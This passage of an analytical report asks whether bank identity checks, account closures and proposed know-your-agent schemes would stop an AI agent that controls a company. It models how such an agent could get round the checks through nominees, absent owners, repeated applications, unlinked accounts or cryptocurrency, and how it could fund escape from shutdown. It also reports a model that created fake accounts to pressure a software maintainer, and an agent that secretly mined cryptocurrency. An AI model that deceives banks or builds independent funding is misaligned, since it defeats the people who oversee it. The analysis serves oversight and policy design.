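To test banks, the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman registered real companies in several countries and wrote to banks to ask for accounts. *Banking bad?*, a summary of their article in the *American Journal of Political Science*, says they approached all the world's internationally connected banks. According to the description published with their replication data, they sent more than 15,000 emails to 5,000 banks. They also wrote to 7,000 intermediaries, firms that set up shell companies and help them get accounts, according to ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions*.

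The researchers tested whether banks follow the risk-based approach, which calls for asking riskier customers more questions. They assigned the companies to banks at random so that any consistent difference in the replies would come from the company or the email, not the choice of bank. The main signal of risk was the country of registration.

| Where the company was registered | What the researchers meant it to signal |
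|---|---|
| Australia or New Zealand | Low risk, as a baseline |
| United Kingdom | A leading financial centre |
| Delaware or California | A powerful country, with one state known for secrecy and one for higher standards |
| British Virgin Islands or Seychelles | Tax evasion |
| Papua New Guinea or Bangladesh | Corruption |
| Pakistan | Terrorist financing |

*Behavioral Institutionalism* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2021), an early version of the study, describes the emails. A research assistant wrote on behalf of a consultancy that wanted to send and receive international transfers. The assistant asked what an account would cost, how long it would take to open and which documents the bank needed. The researchers approached each bank three times, about three months apart.

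Half of the emails contained only this. The others added one or more of five passages about international identity standards, the value of a good reputation, penalties for breaking the rules, the local central bank's requirements, or the owner's wish to stay anonymous. The wish for anonymity should have worried any bank, since the owner was refusing in advance to be identified. The researchers also varied the company's stated revenue among $500,000, $3 million and $30 million to see whether banks would be keener on richer customers or more careful with them.

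They sorted the results into four outcomes:

- *No response*: the bank did not answer.
- *Refusal*: the bank turned the company down, with or without a reason.
- *Compliant*: the bank was willing to open an account and asked for proof of the beneficial owner's identity, such as a certified passport copy or a visit in person.
- *Non-compliant*: the bank was willing to open an account but did not ask for the owner's identity, even after the researchers followed up.

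### How the banks responded

Banks replied to 3,532 of 15,563 approaches, or about 23%. Most of the silence probably wasn't due to caution. Before the experiment, the researchers had sent the same banks a harmless enquiry about whether they served international customers, and about three-quarters had ignored that too. The researchers then tried to phone 95 of the silent banks and could not get through to most of them.

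According to the replication data's description, the banks that engaged were "moderately responsive to risk", but the effects were small, and the banks did not respond to revenue. A bank was about as likely to offer an account to a company with $500,000 in revenue as to one with $30 million.

The strongest warnings had some effect. Banks refused more often when the entity was Pakistani or the email said that the owner would stay anonymous. Companies from the two tax havens received fewer compliant replies than the baseline companies, although the risk-based approach would call for checking them more carefully.

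Banks rarely reacted to risk signals. When they did, they tended to turn the company away, and there was little sign that they asked more questions of the riskier companies they were prepared to accept. ICIJ describes this as a simple choice between accepting and rejecting. The researchers had asked 116 scholars of international political economy to predict the outcome, and the scholars expected much larger differences between risky and safe companies.

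Findley and colleagues compare three explanations for the banks' answers. If banks weighed risk against reward, both risk and expected revenue should have changed their answers, but revenue did not. Psychological biases could explain some of the results, but some effects were smaller than such biases would be expected to produce. The researchers find more support for the third explanation, that bank employees follow routines and send the usual reply to an enquiry about a company account, whoever is asking.

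If that is right, many banks might carry on as before even if "run by an AI agent" were added to their lists of risk factors. Others might refuse every company that mentions an agent, including the many honest ones that use agents as tools.

According to ICIJ, about a third of the replies that asked for more documents did not specify that the documents had to identify the beneficial owner. A bank that asks for "your passport" may receive the passport of whoever wrote the email. The research assistants represented the companies but owned no part of them, so a bank that accepted an assistant's passport would have verified a real person but learned nothing about the owner. Much the same would be true if a bank accepted the passport of an employee of a company run by an AI agent.

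### Limits of the experiment

The experiment measured what banks offered by email, so the results do not show what share of shell companies get accounts. An employee might forget to mention the owner's passport in a reply, but the application form could still require it. Conversely, a bank that asked for all the right documents counts as compliant, even if it would later have accepted a false declaration about who the owner was.

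The companies also had a real person as their owner, one of the three researchers, who could have given a genuine passport to any bank that asked for one. The business areas and revenue figures in the emails came from his research and consulting work. The experiment shows that banks often fail to adjust their questions to the customer, but it did not test whether they would notice a company with no human in charge.

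The emails also predate today's AI agents, and many small companies now apply through an app that requires the owner to take a selfie. Such an app is less likely to skip a check than an employee answering emails. It may also treat applicants even more uniformly, unless someone has programmed an exception.

### Earlier tests on firms that sell companies

The same researchers had already run a similar experiment, *Global Shell Games*, on firms that set up and sell companies. In 2010 and 2011 they sent 7,146 emails to nearly 3,800 of these firms under the names of 21 invented consultants. They asked to buy a company and asked what identification the firm required. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports that 22% of the firms that replied required no identification.

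US firms rarely answered, but 274 of their 660 replies (42%) offered a company without asking for identification. Firms in tax havens were much stricter. On average, a customer would have had to approach more than 25 of them to find one that asked for no identification, compared with about 10 in the wealthy countries of the OECD. Tax havens had been under heavy international pressure to tighten their rules, and many had.

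The researchers repeated the test in 2020 and 2021, after a decade in which many countries adopted stricter rules on ownership. Finding an untraceable company took an average of 10 approaches worldwide, down from 11. The share of approaches that led a firm to ask for a certified identity document fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. The two samples contained different firms, so the apparent decline may not be real, but there is no sign of improvement.

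A country's official grades are also a poor guide to what its firms do. Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017), in *Anonymous shell companies*, compared the behaviour of 1,639 firms in 176 countries with those countries' grades from the Financial Action Task Force. The grade for ownership transparency explained less than 4% of the variation in whether firms followed the rules, and the grades for customer checks explained almost none.

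These firms sell companies, not bank accounts, so someone who buys an untraceable company still has to get a bank to open an account for it. But banks, like company sellers, tend to treat suspicious and ordinary customers alike. A decade of new rules on paper did not visibly change how company sellers behave.

### North Korean front companies

Some of the best evidence on what happens after a front company opens its account comes from US prosecutions of people who helped North Korean IT workers get remote jobs at US companies. Experiments can't show this stage. The workers used stolen or false American identities, and their pay went to North Korea's heavily sanctioned government. People in the United States received the laptops employers sent and installed software or hardware so the workers could use them from abroad.

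In June 2025 the Justice Department announced charges in several fraudulent remote IT worker schemes. In one, Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, two US nationals living in New Jersey, set up Hopana Tech LLC, Tony WKJ LLC and Independent Lab LLC, and created websites and financial accounts for them. The companies had no employees or operations, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. They made the workers appear to belong to legitimate US businesses and received the money from the scheme.

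The accounts took in millions of dollars from US employers, much of which went to partners abroad. A charging document against Kejia Wang mentions accounts at US financial institutions and online money transfer services. The scheme began in about 2021 and reached more than 100 employers. It ended in October 2024, when agents searched eight locations in three states and recovered more than 70 laptops and remote access devices. The front companies may therefore have helped move money for more than three years.

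In a separate case, Erick Ntekereze Prince used a company called Taggcar Inc. to supply workers to US firms from June 2020 to August 2024. Prosecutors charged him in January 2025. Matthew Knoot hosted laptops at his homes in Nashville for about 13 months before the FBI searched his home in August 2023. Both men received 18 months in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes*. In April 2026, one of the Wangs received nine years and the other received seven years and eight months.

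In its announcements, the department describes searches, laptops and seized websites, but never says that a bank's report started the investigation. A bank may still have helped, but suspicious activity reports are confidential, so prosecutors would not normally mention one. If a bank did report the Wangs' companies early on, the money still kept moving for a long time. The 29 accounts linked to the scheme that the authorities seized in June 2025 held only tens of thousands of dollars.

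Banks can catch front companies sooner. In a fraud case in Albany, New York, people registered the names of real companies as trading names and used them to open accounts. A local financial institution reported the suspicious openings and transactions to the FBI in the summer of 2025, and agents carried out searches that August, according to the law firm Constantine Cannon. People had reason to complain in this case, because the money came from fraud and the companies whose names were stolen could be contacted. The Wangs' employers had less reason to complain, because they believed they were paying for ordinary work and mostly received it.

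The North Korean schemes partly resemble a company with an AI controller, in that the person named on the papers was real and lived in the United States while the people doing the work were somewhere else. The parallel isn't exact, because the Wangs knew what they were doing and helped to run the scheme. Kejia Wang managed the other helpers and travelled to China to meet the organisers. A bank that asked who controlled Tony WKJ LLC might have received a true answer that didn't reveal any link to North Korea.

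An AI agent would leave less of the kind of evidence that investigators found, because it doesn't need a house full of employers' laptops. Banks' monitoring software can look for companies that send most of their income abroad, but a company that sells software and spends the proceeds on cloud computing has less reason to do that.

But an agent that depended on human helpers would share the North Koreans' main weakness, because helpers cost money and can go to prison. The Wangs and four others received nearly $700,000, about 14% of the just over $5 million their scheme earned. Prince received about 9% of the salaries in his case, and Knoot received about 6% in his. All of them were within reach of US courts, while most of the people they worked with abroad are still free. Arresting the helper can shut down a company even if the authorities never identify the person or AI giving the instructions.

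### How a bank closes an account

A bank can close a customer's account long before any arrest, and without proving a crime. In the United States, banks are largely free to do this under the terms of the account. Account closure, or debanking, can follow a monitoring alert, a periodic review or a decision to stop serving a whole industry.

A financial crime team or a committee at head office usually decides whether to close an account. The branch employee or relationship manager who knows the company may have little influence. If the company banks through a fintech, the partner bank can insist on closure even if the fintech wants to keep the customer. A payment processor decides separately, so a company may lose its card payments and keep its bank account, or the reverse.

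Cost often matters as much as suspicion when a bank decides whether to close an account. Suppose a small company's account earns a bank $300 a year, and investigating one alert costs $500. A single alert then makes the account unprofitable for that year, even if the company has done nothing wrong. Many banks investigate anyway, but closing the account is cheaper and carries less risk of a fine. A small firm with unusual payments is therefore more likely to lose its account than a large firm with the same payments, because the large firm brings in enough revenue to cover the investigation.

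Customers often receive only a standard letter, partly because suspicious activity reports are secret. UK law also protects this secrecy through an offence of "tipping off". If a bank fully explained every closure except those involving a report, its silence would reveal the report, so it has a motive to say little to everyone. Vague letters also make it harder for customers to argue or sue. An honest founder may never learn what the bank misunderstood, even if they could have easily cleared it up.

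When a bank closes an account, the balance usually still belongs to the customer. The bank lets pending payments clear, deducts what the company owes and sends the rest by transfer or cheque. This can take much longer if the bank suspects fraud, or if a court or the police want the money held. In the UK, a bank that suspects the money comes from crime may first need the National Crime Agency's consent to pay it out. If the owner is on a sanctions list, the bank must freeze the money. A payment processor may also hold on to its reserve.

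When a bank closes an account, other banks do not automatically find out. US banks share some information through private databases such as ChexSystems, which mainly records problems like unpaid overdrafts and suspected fraud. UK firms can report fraud to a shared database run by Cifas, a non-profit organisation. US law also lets financial institutions share information about suspected money laundering, but does not require it. If a bank closes an account because the customer no longer suits it, the closure may not appear in any shared database. The next bank might ask the company about past closures, but would then depend on the company's answer.

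### Political pressure against closures

Banks' freedom to drop customers has become a political issue in the United States. In August 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans*. In it he objected to banks refusing people over their politics, religion or lawful line of business, and called for decisions based on an objective assessment of each customer's risk. He also told regulators to stop criticising banks for "reputation risk", the danger that a customer will make the bank look bad.

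In October 2025 two federal bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the FDIC, proposed a rule to carry out that instruction. In December the OCC published early findings from a review of the nine largest national banks. The OCC concluded that between 2020 and 2023 the banks had restricted services to some lawful industries, including oil and gas, firearms and cryptocurrency.

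The order was not written with AI agents in mind, and a bank can still close an account if it can't establish who owns or controls the company. But a policy of refusing every business that lets an agent make payments would resemble the blanket policies that the order criticises. It would be easier for a bank to defend asking each company who could stop the agent, and refusing those that could not give a satisfactory answer.

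UK law, by contrast, normally requires a bank to give notice before it ends an ongoing account contract, with exceptions that include suspected crime. Notice gives a lawful firm time to find another bank, but an AI agent running a company could use that time to pay its cloud provider in advance or move the balance elsewhere. A bank that suspects only that nobody is supervising the agent may not have evidence of a crime, so it might have to give notice to the kind of company that safety researchers worry about.

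### Closure as a second barrier

Closure matters for AI safety because it can stop a company that has already passed every check at opening. If the Ohio software company loses its account, the processor has nowhere to send the card payments, and the cloud provider's next charge fails. An AI agent running on that provider's machines may then have only days or weeks to find another way to pay. Few other measures could cut off a company's computing power without anyone locating the agent.

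The closure would be just as harmful if the two founders ran the company themselves. They could not pay Friday's salaries, and the clinics might lose their appointment system. The founders would also have to explain the closure to the next bank without knowing why it happened.

How much of this harm is worth accepting depends on how well the bank can tell AI-controlled companies from others. With the imperfect detector in the earlier example, a bank that closed every flagged account would close about 125 accounts belonging to other companies for each one belonging to an AI-controlled company. That is hard to justify unless the average AI-controlled company is extremely dangerous, and many of them might only be selling software.

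Banks would also close some AI-controlled companies' accounts for reasons unrelated to AI control, but slowly. If they closed 2% of business accounts each year at random, about 90% of AI-controlled companies would still have their accounts after five years.

A closed account may also be only a temporary setback. An agent can keep filling in applications without tiring or losing heart, and the *Banking Bad?* results suggest that many banks would send it their usual reply. It can't so easily find another person to name as the owner. The agent loses little more than time when an account is closed, unless the bank records the owner's name in a shared fraud database, which makes that person less useful for the next application. But a shared record also does the most lasting damage to an honest owner whom the bank has misjudged, and it can do so even if the bank never tells the owner why.

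If banks questioned owners before closing their accounts, some honest firms would avoid this harm. The Ohio founders, for example, could show that they can stop their agent. But the bank would have to pay for the conversation, and it has little reason to do that for an account that earns it $300 a year.

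## How far the checks would stop an AI-controlled company

How easily an AI-controlled company can open a bank account depends on which of the five arrangements it uses. An absent owner can answer almost every question on the application truthfully, but someone using a false identity has to deceive the bank from the start.

### What a bank could learn from each check

The table shows what a careful bank could observe if the company sells something lawful and keeps to the business it described. An agent that commits fraud would also have to get past the rules banks use against human fraudsters.

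| Arrangement | Identity check | Ownership declaration | Activity profile | Later review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent owner | A real person with genuine documents | The true owner, named as a control person who may control very little | Payments that fit the forecast | An owner who can't explain the business |
| Nominee | A real person with genuine documents | A false statement that looks like a true one | Payments that fit the forecast, perhaps with a regular fee to the nominee | A nominee who knows little, or who fronts other companies |
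| False identity | A forged document, a face that doesn't match, or details that conflict with other records | An owner who doesn't exist or has never heard of the company | Payments that fit the forecast | Nobody real to answer, or a complaint from the person whose identity it is |
| Existing company whose control changes | Nothing, because the check came before the change | A new owner, if the company was sold and the bank asks again | A break with past payments, if the agent changes the business | A new owner, or an old one who has lost touch with the business |
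| Company with no owner | The control person's identity | An empty section for owners, as many ordinary companies have | Payments that fit the forecast | A manager who can't direct the agent, or no manager at all |

The bank would learn at most from these observations that the named person isn't in charge. It would then have to find out whether someone else or an AI agent is.

A nominee's ownership declaration is hard for the bank to judge. The passport is genuine, and US rules normally let the bank rely on the signed statement. Other information in the file may give reason for doubt. For example, the supposed owner might be a student who claims to have put $200,000 into the company, or might own nine other firms in unrelated trades. But the student's parents could be rich, and some people do own ten firms, so the bank would need to ask questions before drawing a conclusion.

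An absent owner's declaration may be entirely true, and an analyst can't tell from the form whether the owner ever looks at the business. The bank's login records might show this, but someone would have to check them.

For an existing company, the barrier depends almost entirely on the later review, which may be years away. Santander UK's 2015 schedule gave low-risk customers a review every 60 months. If an agent took over such a company at a random moment, the next review would be two and a half years away on average. The reviewer might notice a new owner. If the old owner had stayed, the reviewer would learn nothing new without asking how the company makes its decisions.

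A false identity is the only arrangement that the identity check can stop outright. Every model failed a simple simulated check in AISI's test of April 2025, which suggests that identity checks were a serious obstacle for AI agents at the time.

A company with no owner still needs someone who agrees to be listed as its control person, so the bank faces much the same problem as it does with a nominee.

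Using a nominee or a false identity also involves deceiving the bank, which an agent might decline to do, but banks can't count on that. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes how Anthropic's model Mythos 5, during a cybersecurity test in July, submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused no real-world harm. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*. The model often attacked even where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people, and other developers' models gave similar results.

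*An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs under unusual conditions, with its cybersecurity safeguards switched off. The incident shows that a capable model may create false accounts to reach a goal, but it is weak evidence of how often one would lie on a bank's application form.

### The case that the checks are a strong barrier

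Every company account needs a named person, and an AI agent can't supply one by itself. That person can refuse, go to the police or end up in prison. Once investigators have the name, they can look for other companies the same person fronts. On this view, a lack of people to name could stop an agent even if its applications were flawless.

The legal requirement to name a human is well established. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security problems with AI agents that make payments, notes that identity and anti-money-laundering rules assume the account holder is human.

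The law doesn't require a different human for each company, so one person can front many. Meow doesn't ask customers for a new selfie when they add another company. An agent might therefore need only one or two people to open ten accounts.

A person can refuse only if they understand what they are agreeing to. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) studied 303 job postings on RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026 for AI agents to hire people. Of these, 99 came through channels built for software, but humans can use those channels too, so the figure doesn't show how many postings an AI agent wrote. The site labelled the poster as human in 300 of the 303 cases, including all 99 from the software channels, so workers had no reliable way to tell whether they were working for a person or an AI agent.

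Two researchers independently sorted the postings and classed eight as credential or account fraud and four as impersonation. The impersonation jobs came through the ordinary web page, so humans may well have posted them. Median pay on the site was $25 per worker, and a typical posting attracted 29 applications.

This shows that many people will take small jobs from an unknown employer, but it is weaker evidence that they would act as a company's owner. Workers had filled only 295 of about 12,000 available places. Fronting a company also lasts much longer than an errand and carries more legal risk. The helpers in the Wangs' North Korean scheme, whose work included fronting companies, received nearly $700,000 in total.

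The threat of prosecution also depends on what the person knows. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) considers AI agents that hire people to carry out parts of a crime. Someone who does one task may not know about the crime, and Krook argues that their guilt probably depends on whether they do. Under the law, the agent can't have criminal intent, and its user may never have asked for a crime, so it may be unclear whether anyone is responsible.

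This gap should be narrower at a bank than in many of Krook's examples. A person who signs a statement that they own a company normally knows whether they do, even if they don't know that an AI agent is giving the instructions. If the statement is false, prosecutors could charge the person without proving anything about AI. Prosecutors would have more difficulty if the agent had convinced the person that they really managed the company.

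None of this deters an absent owner, who has agreed to the arrangement and may have broken no law. The owner has no reason to report the agent and might be pleased with it if the business makes money.

Records can lead investigators from one company to others. In the UK, a director's personal code connects all their appointments. A US bank can search its own customers for a shared name or address, but it sees little of what other banks hold. US investigators also have less to search because FinCEN exempted domestic companies from its ownership register. Records help only if someone acts on them, and TD Bank was slow to act on those of five linked shell companies that were its customers.

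The checks are therefore a real obstacle when an AI agent needs a stranger to lie for it, but they barely hinder a company with a willing owner who tells the truth.

### The case that they are weak

Banks look for a person, but they don't have to ask who makes the company's decisions. A person who knowingly helps an AI agent would satisfy them, and so would someone who has been deceived and believes the documents they sign. The agent can also apply to many banks and may need only one to open an account.

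The wider UK and EU tests of control weaken the objection only slightly. A UK bank that looked into an absent owner's company might correctly conclude that no other person controlled it, and investigate no further.

Whether one account is enough depends on what the agent would use it for. *Self-Sovereign Agent* mentions a model that can run an agent for about one dollar an hour in some configurations. At that price, running one copy day and night would cost about $720 a month, so the Ohio company's $40,000 of monthly income could pay for about 55 copies if it had no other expenses. More capable models can cost far more, but a single ordinary account could still keep a small group of agents running.

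The company would still have to earn that money, and a bank account doesn't bring in customers. *Self-Sovereign Agent* sets the condition that an agent's expected revenue over a given period must at least equal its operating costs. These include the AI model, other software, rented computers, transaction fees and the waste from failed attempts. The paper cites a 2025 benchmark in which agents completed only 2.5% of freelance projects to a professional standard. Models have improved a lot since then, so earning enough is probably a much smaller obstacle now.

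An agent with one account is also easy to cut off. The paper describes four levels of independence. At level 2, the agent covers its own costs but still depends on a particular host or on an account tied to someone's identity. Anyone who can close that host or account can stop the agent, however much money it has. At level 3, the agent can start new copies of itself elsewhere without human help, and it persists if it does so faster than others can shut the copies down. An agent might use one bank account to fund the move from level 2 to level 3, but it may not survive if the bank closes the account first.

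### How many applications would it take?

To see why repeated attempts matter, suppose that banks approve 10% of applications from AI-controlled companies. This figure is invented because nobody has measured the real rate. The shell-company experiments recorded only banks' email replies. The approval rate would probably be much higher for a company with an absent owner, and much lower for one with a crudely forged passport.

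If each application independently has a 10% chance of approval, an agent that submits *n* applications has a 1 − 0.9ⁿ chance of getting at least one account. For 20 applications, that is 88%. If banks approved only 1% of applications, the agent would need about 210 to have the same 88% chance.

Real applications would not be independent, because banks ask similar questions and may be looking at the same person. Here are three other ways the 20 applications might turn out:

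- Some names satisfy every bank and the rest satisfy none. If 10% of names are good and the agent uses one name throughout, its chance is 10%, the same as with a single application.
- The agent spreads the 20 applications over five such names. Its chance is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%.
- Each application has a 10% chance, but half of all refusals put the name in a shared database and every other bank then turns it away. With one name, the chance is about 18%, and further applications barely improve it.

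Banks currently often don't share what they learn about applicants. If they did, an agent's ability to fill in forms without tiring would help it much less.

An agent that submits 50 independent applications at a 10% approval rate can expect to open five accounts. If each account then has a 5% chance of being closed each month, its chance of lasting 12 months is 0.95¹², or 54%. On average, 5 × 0.54 = 2.7 accounts remain open after a year.

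Now suppose the five accounts share a signatory, and that when a bank discovers one, the authorities find and close them all. The accounts stay open for a month only if nobody discovers any of the five, which has a probability of 0.95⁵, or 77%. The probability that they stay open for a year is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. The average number still open after a year is 0.23, compared with 2.7 if each account is discovered and closed separately.

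| Accounts at the start | Average number open after a year, if unlinked | Chance that any are open, if unlinked | Chance that any are open, if one discovery closes all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 54% | 54% |
| 2 | 1.1 | 79% | 29% |
| 5 | 2.7 | 98% | 5% |
| 20 | 10.8 | Over 99.9% | Under 0.01% |

Extra accounts protect the agent only if they are unlinked. An agent with five linked accounts is much more likely to lose every account within a year than an agent with only one.

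Both closure assumptions probably overstate how readily banks would close accounts. A rate of 5% a month would remove 46% of these accounts in a year, but a bank may have no reason to act against an AI-controlled company that behaves as expected. Closing every linked account at once would require several banks, or the police, to move quickly. Santander UK kept Customer A's account open for at least 18 months after its own investigator recommended closing it.

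### Stopping one company and stopping hundreds

An agent that wants to keep hundreds of companies running must replace those that lose their bank accounts. If banks approve 10% of its applications and close 5% of its accounts each month, the number of open accounts settles at twice the number of monthly applications. To maintain 300 accounts, it would have to submit 150 applications a month, of which 15 would succeed and replace the 15 accounts that banks close.

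An agent could easily handle the paperwork but would have trouble finding people to act as nominees. If every company had its own nominee, the agent would need 300 people who all kept quiet, and it would have to keep recruiting new ones. Any of them could go to the police, and paying them would reduce the companies' income.

The agent could spend less on nominees by having each one front ten companies. But if one discovery exposed all ten, each group would have a 40% chance of closure every month. With the same 150 applications a month, the agent would have about 37 accounts open at any time instead of 300.

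The checks should therefore work better against an agent that controls hundreds of companies than against one that controls a single company. This matters for AI safety because a large group of companies could pay for far more computing power than one small company, and would be harder to shut down if the companies were separate from each other.

The advantage disappears if hundreds of people each hand their own company to an agent. Each company would have a real owner with a genuine passport and no connection to the other owners, so banks would have no reason to link the accounts, even if the same AI model made the decisions at every company. If a flaw led that model to misuse company money, it could do so at hundreds of companies at about the same time. A bank might notice the pattern among its own customers, but only after the payments had begun.

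### Would an agent need a bank at all?

An agent that can't get a bank account might use cryptocurrency, which it can hold without an identity check. According to *Self-Sovereign Agent*, some services already accept cryptocurrency as payment for using AI models and cloud computing. An agent could then earn money and pay its own running costs without going through a bank's checks.

In *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, Marino and Juels (2025) worry about agents using cryptocurrency because no central authority can normally monitor payments, halt them or freeze accounts on a blockchain, the shared ledger that records the transactions. Banks can do all three with ordinary money, which generally passes through them. Nobody can usually reverse a completed blockchain payment, and the ledger identifies the parties by addresses, not names. An agent could also write a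 smart contract, a program on the blockchain that pays a supplier automatically once the supplier meets set conditions. The supplier wouldn't need to trust the agent, or know that it was an agent.

Agents already use cryptocurrency, with mixed results. One called Terminal of Truths received a wallet containing a little-known token and promoted the token until its holding was worth more than $1 million. Another, Lobstar Wilde, tried to tip someone $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000. A third lost $100,000 to an attacker who slipped it a command. Marino and Juels also report that researchers at Alibaba found an agent opening hidden network connections to mine cryptocurrency without being told to.

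These cases show that agents can acquire cryptocurrency and can lose it quickly. A bank might have stopped or recovered the mistaken payments. Cryptocurrency has no central authority to do this, which also makes it a risky place for an agent to keep the money it needs to operate.

Some controls on cryptocurrency remain. Exchanges that swap it for dollars usually have to identify their customers, as do custodial wallet services, which hold the keys on a customer's behalf. The issuers of some stablecoins, tokens whose value follows an ordinary currency, can freeze the tokens in a particular wallet. Investigators can sometimes use the public ledger to trace a payment to a person. Marino and Juels accept that these controls would lessen the dangers but doubt that they are enough, because some exchanges enforce the rules poorly and criminals still launder money through stablecoins that their issuers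 could freeze.

Cryptocurrency is a poor substitute for a bank account when an agent runs an ordinary business. The Ohio company's customers are clinics that pay by card, and few of them would set up a wallet to buy appointment software. The company would still have to pay wages, taxes and some suppliers in dollars. It could convert cryptocurrency into dollars, but an exchange would normally ask who it was and send the dollars to a bank account.

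An escaped agent whose only goal is to keep running needs much less. It has no staff, and could sell digital services for cryptocurrency and rent computers from providers that accept it. The objection is strongest for this kind of agent, which is also the kind safety researchers worry about most. Bank checks would limit what it could sell and where it could buy, which should slow its growth, but they couldn't prevent it from existing. *Self-Sovereign Agent* similarly concludes that central control of all kinds "affects prevalence, not existence".

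Early agents of this sort may still have financial ties to a human. The paper predicts that developers will at first want a share of the profits, either through a wallet shared with the agent or through regular transfers from the agent's own wallet. Investigators could try to follow that money, as Knobel suggests for companies, and a developer who shares the wallet could cut the agent off by withdrawing the funds. Neither would be possible if the agent had a fully independent wallet.

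Regulators could put a check closer to the agent. *SoK* describes an approach that makes the firm running the infrastructure for agents' wallets, rather than each agent, responsible for identifying customers and watching for money laundering. That firm's role would be much like a bank's. The check would not cover an agent that held its own keys and used no such firm.

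## Proposals for checks that would reveal an AI controller

A bank can complete all its current checks without learning who makes a company's decisions. Payment firms, regulators and researchers have proposed further checks, mostly to prevent fraud. The table shows which arrangements each proposal is most likely to expose.

| Proposal | What it would verify | Where it would help most |
|---|---|---|
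| Know-your-agent check | Which agent is acting, for whom and within what limits | Absent owners who declare their agent |
| A human in person | That a living person stands behind a new or newly sold company | False identities and companies with no owner |
| Proof-of-personhood credential | That a user is human, without giving a name | False identities |
| Duty to declare | Nothing by itself, since it records the company's own statement | Honest absent owners |
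| Repeated contact with the control person | That this person knows the business and can stop the agent | Absent owners, careless nominees and companies whose control has changed |
| Data sharing among banks | Whether the same people or devices appear at other banks | Nominees and false identities that an agent uses more than once |

### Tying an agent to a person and a set of permissions

A know-your-agent (KYA) check establishes which agent is making a request, who it acts for and what that person has allowed it to do. PYMNTS's *Why It's Time to Know Your Agent* (2026) summarises an article by Johnny Ayers, chief executive of Socure, who also wants a record of every action and continuous monitoring against the approved limits. Socure sells identity checks, so this is partly a sales pitch. The American Banker opinion article *AI agents are going to test the limits of bank compliance* proposes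 a similar programme modelled on the checks banks already make on people.

The technical part relies on digital signatures. The signer uses a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed the message and that nobody has altered it since. Suppose one of the Ohio founders wants an agent to pay the company's cloud bill. A KYA check could work like this:

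1. The bank verifies the founder's identity and issues a digital credential in the founder's name.
2. The founder signs a mandate, which states that the agent with a particular key may pay one cloud provider up to $3,000 a month until the end of March.
3. The agent signs each payment request with its own key and attaches the mandate.
4. The bank checks both signatures, the payee, the amount and the date, and makes sure the founder hasn't cancelled the mandate.

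Payment companies have built different parts of this. *Stephen T independent response*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, describes signed mandates in a Google protocol, Mastercard payment tokens that each work for only one agent, and a Visa protocol that recognises agents by their signatures.

The most useful part of a KYA check against an absent owner is the mandate, which would show the bank how much freedom the owner has given an agent. The bank can't learn this from the payments. If the mandate had no spending limit, end date or approval step, the bank could ask the owner how they supervise the agent.

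A signature shows which key an agent used, but not the agent's AI model or instructions. The company that supplies the agent could replace the model and keep the key. Even the same model can be inconsistent, since one prompt can produce different answers, according to an International Monetary Fund note cited in *Know your agent* (Gordon, 2026). A bank could therefore identify the agent and still be unable to predict what the agent would do.

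### What the 2026 pilots tested

On August 27, 2026, Hong Kong's financial regulators chose 36 projects, from nearly 100 proposals, for a supervised trial of AI agents in finance. The projects cover tasks such as taking on new customers and making payments, and some will test whether one AI system can oversee another. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority, which supervises the territory's banks, reported no test results in its August release, *First cohort of GenA.I. Sandbox++*, because the technical trials were to start later in the year.

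One of the projects is a KYA check. The payments arm of HKT, a Hong Kong telecoms company, plans to develop an "Agentic ID" that ties each agent to a verified person or business. HKT (2026) argues that KYC and KYB checks were not designed to verify agents or to settle who is responsible for them.

The HKMA went further in a November 2 discussion paper on banks' use of agents, asking whether to create a central register of trusted agents and set KYA standards, according to *香港金管局公布四项金融科技措施 涵盖AI代理及跨境支付等* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 金融界. The paper gives preliminary views and creates no new obligations, according to Contestability's *Making agentic banking decisions contestable*. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong Launches Project SAGE to Study AI Agents in Finance* (2026) reports that on the same day the HKMA launched Project SAGE, which will study how to verify an agent's identity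 and authority.

On November 20, *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (Daly, 2026) described two other pilots that had already handled transactions. In one, Visa worked with the business payment companies BILL and Billtrust. After the buyer approves an invoice, an agent starts the payment, Billtrust authenticates the agent using Visa's protocol, and BILL completes the payment.

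In the other, Hyundai Card, a South Korean card company, let an agent manage euros in an account with Kinexys, JPMorgan's blockchain unit. The agent could request currency trades under a signed mandate. A second agent, at Kinexys, checked the first agent's identity and authority and compared the request with the mandate. It could then make the trade, refer it to a human or refuse it.

JPMorgan is testing agents with a corporate client, Hyundai Card, but refuses to let outside agents operate customers' accounts directly. The two positions are compatible because Hyundai Card declared its agent in advance and agreed on its limits. Neither pilot tested whether a bank could detect an undeclared agent.

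### Agents that don't declare themselves

The main limit of every Know Your Agent (KYA) scheme so far is that it is built to recognise agents that identify themselves and does not search for hidden ones. If an agent logs in with the bookkeeper's password, it appears to be the bookkeeper, and the KYA check never starts.

Even when an agent is declared, a scheme can fail to reveal an AI controller if it ties the agent to a company instead of a person. HKT's design allows either. An agent that controlled a company and held its key could sign its own mandate, and every signature would be valid. To reveal the AI controller, the scheme would have to lead to a human who approves the mandate by some means the agent can't use, such as a face scan on the owner's own phone. That would expose a company with no owner, but a nominee would probably approve whatever the agent sent.

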